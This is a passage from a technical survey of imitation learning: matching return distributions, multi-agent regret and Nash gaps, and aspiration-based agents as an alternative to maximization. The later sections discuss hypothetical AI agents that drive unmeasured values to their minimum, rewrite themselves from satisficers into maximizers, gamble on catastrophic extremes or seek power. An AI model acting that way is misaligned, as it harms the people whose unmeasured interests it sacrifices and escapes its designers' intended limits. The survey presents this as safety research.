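The distance is 0.5 for every value of $q$. When $q=\tfrac12$, the learner matches the expert's occupancy measure at every step and the expert's average return, but a quarter of the learner's runs have zero return. As on the ten-step machine, the occupancy measure doesn't show whether an action followed a good start or a bad one.

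With $q=1$, the learner never earns less than the expert and often earns more, yet the distance between their return distributions is still 0.5. Such a distance counts returns above the expert's as errors, just like returns below.

### A policy that sees the reward collected so far

The remedy is to let the policy see a running total of its reward. Let $G_h$ be the reward collected before step $h$. The target policy takes each action as often as the expert does on average in the same state, at the same step and with the same total:

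$$\pi_h(a\mid s,g)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_E}\big(a_h=a \,\big|\, s_h=s,\;G_h=g\big).$$

This policy has exactly the expert's return distribution, even if the expert's choices depend on its whole history. At the start, both policies are in the same state with a total of 0. Suppose that at step $h$ they have the same joint distribution of state and total. For each state and total, they then take each action equally often. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the next total is the current total plus the reward for that action, so the joint distributions also agree at step $h+1$. The total after the last step is the return, so the return distributions are the same.

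There may be too many possible totals to track. If every trajectory has a different return, each total identifies a whole history, and the policy needs a separate entry for each of exponentially many histories. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to the nearest multiple of a small number θ, which leaves about $H/\theta$ possible totals. Rounding changes each reward by at most θ/2, so it changes each return by at most $H\theta/2$. This error can affect both the expert's returns and the learner's, so the best policy that tracks rounded totals is within $H\theta$ of the expert.

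### The two algorithms

RS-BC, short for risk-sensitive behavior cloning, needs only the demonstrations and the reward:

1. Round the rewards and compute the running total at every step of every demonstration.
2. Count how often the expert took each action in each combination of step, state and total.
3. Use these frequencies as the policy's probabilities, and choose uniformly in combinations that never came up.

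RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transition) also needs the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action:

1. Add up the rounded rewards in each demonstration, and make a histogram of the returns.
2. Among all policies that see the running total, find the one whose return distribution is closest to the histogram.

The second step is a linear program. Its variables are the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each combination of step, state and total. The constraints make these frequencies consistent with the dynamics, and the Wasserstein distance can also be written in linear form.

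The table gives the number of demonstrations sufficient for an error of at most ε with probability at least $1-\delta$, leaving out constants and some logarithms. $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions. The bound for ordinary imitation comes from Foster and colleagues.

| Method | What the learner has besides demonstrations | What it matches | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
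| Behavior cloning | Nothing | Expected return | $\dfrac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\dfrac1\delta$ |
| RS-BC | Reward | Return distribution | $\dfrac{SH^6}{\varepsilon^3}\ln\dfrac1\delta\Big(A+\ln\dfrac1\delta\Big)$ |
| RS-KT | Reward and dynamics | Return distribution | $\dfrac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\dfrac1\delta$ |

RS-BC's bound is worse than the ordinary one by a factor of about $H^3/\varepsilon$. Part of the increase comes from rounding, because a more precise match requires finer rounding, which creates more totals that the demonstrations have to cover.

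RS-KT's bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. Including constants, it is $2H^2/\varepsilon^2\cdot\ln(2/\delta)$ demonstrations, or about 2,950 for an error of 5% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence.

RS-KT needs so few demonstrations because it learns only the distribution of the expert's returns, not the expert's behavior. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of this estimate using only the number of samples. Because the algorithm knows the dynamics and the reward, it can then compute which policy would produce those returns. It needs the reward in every state, including those the expert never visited, because its policy may go there. RS-BC uses only the rewards along the demonstrations, so recorded rewards would be enough.

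By contrast, ordinary imitation with an unknown reward has to learn how the expert behaves throughout the environment. Even when the dynamics are known, the number of demonstrations it needs in the worst case grows with the number of states.

RS-BC's bound is extremely loose. With two states, two actions, five steps and the same accuracy and confidence, its explicit version requires almost three trillion demonstrations. In simulations of problems this size, 20 demonstrations gave an average error of 0.08, less than 2% of the largest possible return.

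### Why total variation distance asks too much

Lazzati and Metelli also prove that these results depend on the choice of distance. They construct an environment in which an algorithm with $(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ demonstrations still has an expected total variation distance of at least $1/(2e)\approx 0.18$ from the expert, even if it knows the dynamics and the reward.

In the hard case with 11 states and 10 steps, the path after the first state is random, and each of $10^9$ paths is equally likely. Only the expert's last action matters, and it can depend on the path in any way. After a billion demonstrations, about 37% of the paths have never appeared. On those paths the learner has to guess, and with two actions it guesses wrong half the time.

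Each combination of step, state and action has a different power of ten as its reward, so the digits of the return identify the entire trajectory, including every wrong guess. Matching the distribution of returns in total variation distance therefore requires matching the probability of every trajectory. But the rewards at the last step are at most $10^{-220}$, so wrong guesses there hardly change the Wasserstein distance.

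Wasserstein distance is the sensible choice if the reward measures everything that matters. If the last action also matters for some other reason, the distance barely reflects a real difference in behavior, because the reward for that action is tiny.

### Fifty random environments

For each setting, Lazzati and Metelli generated 50 random environments and experts, and gave each algorithm between 20 and 10,000 demonstrations. They compared their algorithms with behavior cloning and with MIMIC-MD, an ordinary imitation method that is given the environment's dynamics. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's returns after 10,000 demonstrations, with rewards rounded to multiples of 0.05.

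| Expert and environment | Behavior cloning | MIMIC-MD | RS-BC | RS-KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses history, 2 states, 5 steps | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Uses history, 2 states, 20 steps | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Uses history, 50 states, 5 steps | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Memoryless, 2 states, 5 steps | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

When the expert uses history, behavior cloning stops improving with more data. In the smallest environments, its error was already 0.072 after 300 demonstrations, while RS-BC's error kept falling. Behavior cloning did best at every sample size when the expert was memoryless, because it didn't have to split its data across running totals that the expert ignored.

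The return in the five-step environments can be anything from 0 to 5, so an error of 0.068 is small. The three-step example shows that a memoryless policy can miss by much more, but the random environments didn't produce errors that large. However, the experts were also random. Their action probabilities came from multiplying the history by random numbers, so they weren't using it for any purpose. A person who deliberately makes up for a bad start is more like the expert in the three-step example, and cloning such a person might produce larger errors.

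Part of the 0.068 may also be avoidable without using history. Behavior cloning and MIMIC-MD aren't designed to match returns, so another memoryless policy might come closer. Lazzati and Metelli didn't compute the best one because the problem doesn't seem to have a convex form that standard solvers could handle.

Coarser rounding, to multiples of 0.5, raised RS-KT's error in the smallest environments to 0.106, worse than cloning, but raised RS-BC's only to 0.022. Lazzati and Metelli describe RS-KT's error as near the worst case, which they put at about 0.2, but their bound of $H\theta$ is 2.5 here. When the rewards were already multiples of θ, so that rounding changed nothing, both algorithms had an error of 0.004.

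In theory, RS-KT should do best in large environments. Lazzati and Metelli tested this with 300 states and 5 actions. The linear program was too slow, so they measured only the error of RS-KT's histogram, which fell from 0.169 with 20 demonstrations to 0.008 with 10,000. The full algorithm's error should be at most about twice the histogram's. The errors of RS-BC and behavior cloning stayed near 0.17 throughout.

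A shortage of data may not fully explain why those two failed to improve. Ten thousand demonstrations give about 33 visits per state at each step, while in the 50-state environments cloning had reached an error of 0.035 with only about six visits per state at each step.

All of these environments are small and tabular, so the algorithms store a separate entry for every state. None of the data came from real tasks. Lazzati and Metelli also don't prove lower bounds, which would show whether their algorithms need as many demonstrations as the theorems allow.

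### What a match under one reward leaves free

Suppose the reward counts parcels delivered, and the expert always avoids the road past a school. A policy that uses that road can still match the expert's probability of delivering each number of parcels. RS-KT does not favor the expert's route, because it uses only the returns from the demonstrations.

RS-BC is safer in this respect. Its target policy reaches each combination of state and total as often as the expert does, and acts there as the expert does on average. Summed over the totals, its occupancy measure therefore equals the expert's. With enough data, RS-BC matches the expert's average under every other reward that is summed over steps, and it avoids the school road because the expert never takes it. RS-KT needs much less data but lacks this protection.

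RS-BC can still combine actions in ways the expert never would. On the ten-step machine, its target policy makes a new choice between AB and BA for every pair of steps, so it sometimes plays B twice in a row.

If the true reward is one of $d$ known candidates, the policy can keep a running total for each. The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs then grows only with $\ln d$, but the linear program grows exponentially with $d$. With five steps and θ = 0.05, one reward has 101 possible totals, and three rewards have about a million combinations of totals.

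The robust version matches the return distribution under every possible reward at once:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{r}\; W\big(\eta^{r}_{\pi},\,\eta^{r}_{\pi_E}\big).$$

Matching the whole distribution of returns under every reward means matching the average, as an occupancy match does, and also the spread and the tails. A policy that drives past the school would fail to match, because one of the possible rewards penalizes doing so.

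About $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2\cdot\ln(1/\delta)$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under all rewards simultaneously. The bound for ordinary imitation is of the same order. The proof rounds the rewards to leave a finite number of reward functions, and the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of that number. If the learner knows the dynamics and can solve the minimization, its policy is then within 2ε of the expert under every reward. But nobody has an efficient way to solve the minimization, which searches over all history-dependent policies, and Lazzati and Metelli assume an oracle that solves it.

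An exact robust match determines the probability of every trajectory, because it covers the power-of-ten reward, whose returns identify every trajectory. Reproducing these probabilities can take exponentially many demonstrations, while a near robust match takes far fewer, so a near match can't always determine them. Harms that depend on a particular sequence of actions may therefore still differ.

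### Larger tasks with an unknown reward

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) work with simulated robots. Their method, DistIRL, learns from recordings alone, without assuming a known reward. They treat the reward for each state and action as random and try to infer its distribution.

DistIRL compares returns by *first-order stochastic dominance*. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to fall at or below it. With $F_E$ and $F_\pi$ as the probabilities that expert and learner get a return of at most $z$, the objective measures how far the expert fails to dominate the learner:

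$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\max\big(F_E(z)-F_\pi(z),\,0\big)\,dz.$$

The method searches for rewards that make this failure small, trains the policy to do better under them, and repeats. In the three-step example, a learner that always declines the last reward and one that always takes it are both 0.5 from the expert in Wasserstein distance, but the dominance measure is 0 for the learner that declines and 0.5 for the one that takes it. Wu and colleagues want this asymmetry because inverse reinforcement learning assumes the expert does better than the learner under the true reward.

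The experiments used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with random penalties for risky movement. HalfCheetah, for instance, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step where it ran too fast. The experts were risk-averse, and each learner had ten demonstrations. The table gives average returns.

| Task | Expert | DistIRL | Behavior cloning | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,540 | 3,469 | 2,828 | 1,259 |
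| Hopper | 892 | 886 | 346 | 260 |
| Walker2d | 1,478 | 1,526 | 1,321 | 798 |

On a version of HalfCheetah with skewed random rewards, Wu and colleagues changed only DistIRL's objective, from dominance to matching mean returns. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the worst variant and 1 is the best. This is good evidence that the dominance objective helps with learning from risk-averse experts.

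The table is weaker evidence that the learner reproduces the expert's whole return distribution, because it contains only averages. For HalfCheetah, Wu and colleagues also plotted return distributions from 200 runs. DistIRL's distribution was closer to the expert's than the distribution from a Bayesian method that matches means.

The policy step also falls short of the theory, because maximizing the dominance measure directly is intractable. The policy instead maximizes one risk measure, by default the CVaR of the worst 5% of returns. Wu and colleagues chose this measure in advance, and their experts had also trained on CVaR, so the choice was already close to the experts' attitude to risk. They report that other measures also work if they aren't too far from the expert's preference. DistIRL's policy depends only on the current state, so it couldn't copy the expert in the three-step example,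 however accurate the learned reward was.

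## Imitating several agents at once: equal value, unequal incentives to deviate

When several agents share an environment, a policy can reproduce the expert's behavior exactly and still fail because one agent stops following it. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study this with a coordinator that recommends an action to each agent, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers. The app learns from the recorded recommendations of an expert coordinator, which may be an earlier version of the app. It isn't given the drivers' preferences, and drivers are free to ignore its suggestions.

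### The value gap and the regret gap

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be driver $i$'s expected return when everyone follows the recommendations of policy π. The *value gap* is the imitation gap for whichever driver loses most when the learner replaces the expert:

$$\max_i \big[J_i(\pi_E)-J_i(\pi)\big].$$

A *deviation* φ is a rule for what one driver does instead, given the current state and the recommendation. Let $J_i(\pi,\phi)$ be driver $i$'s expected return from using φ while everyone else obeys. The *regret* of π is the most that any one driver can gain by deviating, and the *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the expert's:

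$$R(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\phi}\big[J_i(\pi,\phi)-J_i(\pi)\big],\qquad \text{regret gap}=R(\pi)-R(\pi_E).$$

If the app sends someone along a 30-minute route when a 20-minute one is open, its regret is at least ten minutes. If its regret is zero, nobody gains by ignoring it, and its recommendations form a *correlated equilibrium*.

Tang and colleagues split a driver's gain from deviating into three parts:

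$$J_i(\pi,\phi)-J_i(\pi)=\big[J_i(\pi,\phi)-J_i(\pi_E,\phi)\big]+\big[J_i(\pi_E,\phi)-J_i(\pi_E)\big]+\big[J_i(\pi_E)-J_i(\pi)\big].$$

The last bracket is the ordinary imitation gap. The middle bracket is the gain from deviating under the expert, which the learner can't change. The first bracket compares the learner with the expert after a driver has left the recommended path, and recordings of drivers who stayed on it may contain no information about that case.

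This problem doesn't arise with a single agent. When that agent deviates, it replaces the whole policy, so its best possible return doesn't depend on who made the recommendations. That return cancels out when the regrets are subtracted, so the regret gap equals the value gap.

### A perfect match that leaves a gain of 8

Tang and colleagues use a small game to prove that the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is large. In a ten-step version, two drivers always receive the same reward, and each can choose move 1, 2 or 3.

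- At the start, the moves (1, 1) put both drivers on a slow road, which pays 0 at every step. Any other pair of moves takes them to a junction.
- At the junction, the moves (2, 1) open a fast road, which pays each driver 1 at each of the last eight steps. Any other pair leads to the slow road.

The expert and the learner both recommend (1, 1) at the start. At the junction, the expert would recommend (3, 3), while the learner would recommend (1, 1).

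| What the drivers do | Each driver's return under the expert | Each driver's return under the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Both obey | 0 | 0 |
| Driver 1 plays 2 at the start, then obeys | 0 | 0 |
| Driver 1 plays 2 at the start and at the junction | 0 | 8 |

When both drivers obey, they never reach the junction. The learner then matches the expert's occupancy measure and the probability of every trajectory, so it would also pass Lazzati and Metelli's robust test under every reward. But driver 1 can gain 8 under the learner's policy by playing action 2 twice. The same deviation doesn't work under the expert's policy, because driver 2 plays action 3 at the junction. The expert's regret is 0 and the learner's is 8, or $H-2$ in a game with $H$ steps.

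More data from the usual path can't help, since it would only show (1, 1) and the slow road again. Here "elsewhere" means situations off that path. The missing information is what the expert would have recommended at a junction that no one reaches when everyone follows its recommendations.

The game is an odd example of bad behavior, though, because driver 1's deviation benefits driver 2 just as much, and the expert leaves the same 8 points unclaimed. Regret measures the incentive to disobey, but whether disobeying hurts anyone else depends on the game.

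### When one match implies the other

If the regret gap is zero under every possible reward, and drivers can use any deviation, then the value gap is zero too. To prove this, Tang and colleagues take a reward of −1 for one combination of state and actions and 0 for everything else. A driver can always get 0 by avoiding that combination, so the regret is the expected number of times it occurs when everyone obeys. Equal regret therefore means the combination occurs equally often under the learner and the expert. Repeating this for every combination shows that their occupancy measures are equal, and so are their returns.

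A learner can match the expert's regret under the true reward and still achieve a lower value. Suppose two drivers each get a reward of 2 if both take the new road, 1 if both take the old road, and 0 if they split up. The expert recommends the new road to both, and the learner recommends the old one. Neither driver gains by switching alone under either policy, so both policies have zero regret, but each driver gets 1 less under the learner.

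The converse fails even when the values agree under every reward, as in the junction game. Value depends only on the states obedient drivers visit, while regret also depends on the states a deviating driver can reach.

### Covering every state, or asking the expert

One way to get the missing information is to assume *coverage*, meaning that the expert spends at least a share β of its time in every state. Multi-agent versions of behavior cloning and inverse reinforcement learning then have a regret gap of at most the order of

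$$\frac{\varepsilon u H}{\beta},$$

where ε is the learner's average error per step and $u$ is a multi-agent version of the recoverability constant, which limits the damage one step can do. The shares add up to 1, so with 10,000 states $1/\beta$ is at least 10,000. For a single agent, practice in the environment removed a factor of the horizon from the worst case. It doesn't remove $1/\beta$ here.

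MALICE, one of Tang and colleagues' two algorithms, also assumes coverage but reduces the bound to the order of $\varepsilon uH$ by reweighting the demonstrations. If a deviating driver would reach the junction 50 times as often as the expert does, a mistake there counts 50 times as much. The improvement is partly offset because ε now measures the reweighted error. The states with the largest weights also have few demonstrations, so this error is harder to make small.

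BLADES doesn't need coverage, but like DAgger for one agent, it needs an expert who answers queries. In each round, every driver tries every deviation, and the expert gives its recommendations for the states they reach. The learner then trains on all the answers. The bound for BLADES is also of order $\varepsilon uH$.

Tang and colleagues ran no experiments, and neither algorithm is practical as written. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, point out that both loop over all possible deviations, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and three actions, one driver has $3^{30}$ deviations, about 206 trillion.

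### How far from a Nash equilibrium?

Without a coordinator, each player follows a separate policy. The policies form a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing only their own. The *Nash gap* is the most that any player could gain this way, and policies with a large Nash gap are exploitable. *Matching Multiple Experts* studies when imitating a Nash equilibrium leads to policies close to an equilibrium.

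An exact occupancy match is enough if the expert visits every state, because the learner then acts like the expert everywhere. If the expert never visits some states, the Nash gap can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest order possible, as in an endless version of the junction game.

Matching only how often the players visit each state isn't enough either, even if the expert visits every state. In the paper's example, two players earn an average of 2/3 per step when they choose the same action. A learner that makes them choose different actions visits each state just as often but earns −1 per step. Here, though, the value gap would also reveal the problem.

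Exploitability is hard to calculate even when the size of the matching error is known. Computing just the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can find one in general. The hardness result holds even for one-shot, two-player games with known payoffs.

There is a usable upper bound when every player has a dominant strategy, a policy that is best whatever the others do. If the expert plays these strategies, the Nash gap is at most

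$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for $n$ players, where ε is the average difference between learner and expert in action probabilities, measured on the expert's states for the player with the largest difference. Unseen states matter less here because a player's best deviation is to return to the expert's own policy. With two players, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4, and the largest possible gap is 20. With γ = 0.99, however, the bound is 400 and the largest possible gap is 200, so the bound is empty.

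Without dominant strategies, the bound becomes $(2n\varepsilon+\delta(\varepsilon))/(1-\gamma)^2$. The new term δ(ε) is the most that a player's best response can change, on the expert's states, when the other players' policies change by ε. Best responses often change abruptly. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but if an opponent plays rock one percentage point too often, the best response is paper every time. That makes δ at least 4/3. With γ = 0.9 the bound is then above 140, although always playing paper gains only 0.15 in total. So a large δ doesn't mean that a policy is easy to exploit.

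The paper also tests the bound on a game of tag on a 2-by-3 grid. The Nash gap and δ tended to rise together as the cloning error grew, and rewarding players for acting more randomly lowered δ. But each imitation policy was a computed equilibrium with noise added at every state, so the tests don't show what a trained imitator would do in states missing from its data.

### Cloned players in a grid world

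In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) tested imitators on data from computed equilibria. Two players race to a corner of a 3-by-3 grid, and the first to arrive gets 1 while the other gets −1. With behavior cloning, the Nash gap stayed constant as the number of demonstrations grew. Demonstrations from a mixture of equilibria covered more states and lowered the gap, but adding more of them didn't shrink the gap further.

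This is good evidence that an ordinary training method produces an exploitable policy, at least in a game with 72 states. The result also depends on how the cloned policy acts in states where it has no data. In the team's earlier analysis, it picks actions uniformly at random in those states.

Freihaut and colleagues explain the failure with a three-state game, shown here with simplified payoffs. Player 2 first chooses between a quiet room, where nobody scores, and a contest that lasts nine steps. At each step of the contest, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 with the right move and loses 3 to player 2 with the wrong one. The expert always makes the right move, so player 2 stays out and the demonstrations never include the contest. A cloned player 1 therefore has to guess, and loses 1 per step on average. Player 2 can expect to gain 9 by entering, this time at player 1's expense.

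Player 2 would have lost 9 points by entering the contest against the expert. Demonstrations that cover every sensible deviation against the expert can therefore still miss deviations that would benefit a player against the learner. Freihaut and colleagues prove that any method that can't query the expert needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations to bring the Nash gap down to ε. Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which a deviating player could visit some state more often than the expert does, where the deviation can be a best response to any policy. If $C_{\max}$ is infinite, no amount of data is enough. MALICE's reweighting doesn't remove this limit.

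Their own method, MAIL-WARM, fixes one player to the expert's policy and trains the other to reach as many states as possible. It then queries the expert for its actions in those states, repeats this with the roles reversed, and clones the expert's actions. In the grid world, its Nash gap fell as it made more queries. The number of queries needed to reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^8$ for the team's earlier method, MURMAIL. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many queries instead of 256 times as many.

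Reaching every state is impossible in large games, but a learner can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a game is linear in known features, the demonstrations only need to cover the features that deviations lead to. A state missing from the data then matters less if its features resemble those of states that do appear. The features still have to distinguish states that call for different actions. If every state had the same features, coverage would be perfect, but the learner couldn't tell the junction from the slow road. Viano and colleagues also built a neural-network version that queries the expert and clearly beat behavior cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

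### When the other players respond

Regret and the Nash gap both assume that everyone else keeps the same policy after one player deviates. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) object that real opponents adapt. They study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who choose patrols and poachers who choose where to hunt. The rangers want to infer the poachers' rewards so they can plan better patrols.

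Even unlimited observations of how poachers respond to one fixed patrol may not be enough to learn their rewards. Poachers who avoid the north may dislike the site or fear the rangers, and only a change of patrol would reveal which. Bergerault and colleagues therefore choose patrols partly to learn from the responses. After an initial exploration phase, the leader's loss from planning with the learned reward shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of further observations. In a simulated anti-poaching task, their method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that learned from an equilibrium computed with the true rewards.

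## Agents given a target return instead of a maximum

In every case so far, the target came from an expert's behavior. A designer can also choose a target score and tell an agent to reach it. Theorists have proposed this mainly as a safer alternative to maximizing the score.

### What maximizing does to omitted quantities

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can put only some of them into an agent's objective. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. They prove that if the agent maximizes this objective and settles in some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

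Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective contains only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0, the agent ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their own run of the example, the true value rose at first and then fell, and every pair of attributes they tried as the objective eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

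They also show when the loss has no limit. Roughly, this requires that any large enough change to the world be impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute be able to fall far enough. They propose stopping the agent from changing omitted attributes, or continuing to update its objective as it works.

Another remedy is to give the agent a target return instead of a maximum. An agent that only has to bring revenue and engagement to a total of 10 has no reason to take resources from diversity and well-being, so those two can each stay at 5. But they can also drop to 0, because the target doesn't cover them.

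### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* for choosing an option that meets an acceptable level, called the aspiration level, instead of searching for the best one. Someone has to set that level well. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that a simple satisficing learner never stops exploring if its aspiration level is too high.

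A satisficer may also go far beyond its target. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines an agent whose goal is to make an expected number of at least 9 paperclips. Being 90% sure of having made ten is enough. But if the agent can rewrite its own code, it can also meet the goal by becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer's expected number of paperclips is at least as high as a satisficer's. This may even be easier. The goal permits this change, but the agent won't necessarily make it. A satisficer that already expects to reach 9 has no particular reason to rewrite itself.

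A reader of the essay, BruceyB, came up with a case where the agent does have a reason to rewrite itself. On a game show, the agent tosses a coin and gets 8 paperclips if it loses. If it wins, the host offers 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total is 8.5, which is below its target. A maximizer would hold out for 10, so its expected total is 9. However, this depends on the agent deciding one move at a time. A satisficer that planned all its moves in advance could choose to refuse the 9, so it wouldn't need to rewrite itself.

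The agent's behavior also depends on how satisficing is defined. An agent that only needs an expected 9 paperclips would accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because that averages 10. If the agent instead caps the count at 9 in each outcome and maximizes the average, this gamble is almost worthless. But then it is already a maximizer, and Armstrong worries that such agents might obsessively count the paperclips they have.

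### A planner that meets its target exactly

An agent that must hit its target exactly can't simply maximize, because it would overshoot. *Aspiration-based designs* (Heitzig, 2024) describes a planner for such targets. The agent has a correct model of its environment, in which no state repeats. Its task is to make the expected total of some measured quantity equal to a target $E$. The quantity could be a temperature or a number of apples, and more of it need not be better.

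The planner first works backward from the end of the task. For each state $s$ it finds the lowest and highest expected totals still possible, $V_{\min}(s)$ and $V_{\max}(s)$, and for each action $a$ the corresponding $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ and $Q_{\max}(s,a)$. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Give each action its own target $E(s,a)$, the value in that action's range closest to the current target $E(s)$.
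2. Pick one action whose target is at or below $E(s)$ and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between them with probabilities that make the average target equal $E(s)$.
4. Observe the next state $s'$, and put the new target at the same relative position in its range:

$$\lambda=\frac{E(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)},\qquad E(s')=V_{\min}(s')+\lambda\big[V_{\max}(s')-V_{\min}(s')\big].$$

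The last step keeps the average at $E(s,a)$ even though the environment determines $s'$. $Q_{\min}$ is the average, over possible next states, of what the step adds plus $V_{\min}(s')$, and $Q_{\max}$ is the same average with $V_{\max}(s')$. If every next state's target is a fraction λ of the way from $V_{\min}(s')$ to $V_{\max}(s')$, the average of what the step adds plus the target is a fraction λ of the way from $Q_{\min}$ to $Q_{\max}$, which is $E(s,a)$.

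In Heitzig's example, a household robot shops for apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three apples or six, so the expected number of apples ranges from 3 to 6 for walking and from 2 to 4 for the bus. Suppose the target is an expected 2.5 apples. If the planner considers the bus and staying at home, it takes the bus, because 2.5 lies within the bus's range. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so a robot that reaches the market gets a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market with probability 2/3, it averages 2.5 apples overall.

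*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the planner to several quantities at once. The target is a region, such as "ten apples or oranges in total, for at most 1 euro each". For $d$ quantities, the planner finds $d+1$ reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the region. With two quantities, these totals are the corners of a triangle.

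At each step, the planner picks one candidate action freely and one toward each corner of the current state's triangle. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the target region into the range that candidate can reach, shrinking the copy if necessary. It then chooses probabilities that bring the average back inside the original region, while giving the free candidate as much probability as possible. After acting, it fits the region into the next state's triangle in a similar way.

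Once the reference policies are known, planning time grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long the search for reference policies takes, but on random test problems, the number of policies they had to try grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

### The best policy half the time and the worst the other half

Suppose returns range from 0 to 10 and the target is 5. An agent can get an expected return of exactly 5 by tossing a coin at the start and following either the best policy or the worst one for the whole run. Heitzig uses such a mixture to prove that every target between the minimum and the maximum is reachable, but then warns against using it. If the task were to restore the Earth's pre-industrial average temperature, the agent might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

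The coin toss works the same way as the mixtures that match feature expectations, and adding more quantities to match doesn't prevent it. A suitably weighted random choice among Dima and colleagues' $d+1$ reference policies would also hit a target point exactly. The coin toss is a constructed example, and Heitzig doesn't claim that a trained agent has done this. The planner is designed to avoid such extremes, but it still guarantees only the average. The table shows different ways for the robot to average 2.5 apples.

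| How the robot averages 2.5 apples | No apples | Three apples | Six apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best or worst policy, chosen at the start | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| Planner that takes the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Planner that randomizes between walking and staying home | 17% | 83% | 0% |

An average may be good enough for apples, because the household keeps a stock and a good week can make up for a bad one. It isn't good enough for the climate, where a good period doesn't make up for a bad one.

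The rule in step 1 also affects the spread. Suppose the robot can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of 1. With Heitzig's rule, it always ends up with one apple. If it rescaled the target to each action's range, it would end up with zero or two apples half the time. With Heitzig's rule, though, an agent whose current target lies outside the chosen action's range behaves like a pure minimizer or maximizer from then on. Replacing the extreme policies that define the ranges with more moderate ones would reduce this problem.

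### Choosing among policies that hit the target

Many policies hit the target, so the designer can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, each of which depends on something the target doesn't provide.

| Criterion | What it favors | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance | Totals near the target in every run | That the measured quantity covers what matters |
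| Limits on event probabilities | Keeping named events rare | A list of the events to avoid |
| Low disordering potential | States where the agent couldn't make the future very unpredictable | Known transition probabilities and a good description of the state |
| Closeness to a default policy | Acting as people or other agents usually do | A default policy that behaves acceptably |
| Information gain | Learning more about the environment | That exploring is safe |
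| Random choice among adequate actions | No action in particular | That few adequate actions are harmful |

Requiring low variance rules out the coin toss between 0 and 10, which has a variance of 25, if some policy earns close to 5 every time. Limiting the probability of an event also works if the designer names the right event. A requirement that the return be 0 in at most 1% of runs would still allow an agent that earns 0.1 half the time and 9.9 otherwise.

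Disordering potential is the largest entropy the agent could give to the future if it tried:

$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the largest entropy still possible after action $a$, including the randomness of its outcome. If the agent can choose among 1,000 final states in its last step, and each choice has a certain outcome, $H$ is $\log 1{,}000$. The idea is to limit the damage from an internal failure and, more loosely, to discourage the agent from seeking power. How strongly we should expect agents to seek power is disputed. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the common argument that power is useful for many different goals.

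Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright, since an agent could exploit a flawed safety measure just as it could exploit a flawed reward. They suggest combining the criteria into a score and making low-scoring actions more likely without ruling out the rest. This borrows the idea behind agents called quantilizers, which is that an adequate action chosen at random is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

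### Asking a trained policy for a return

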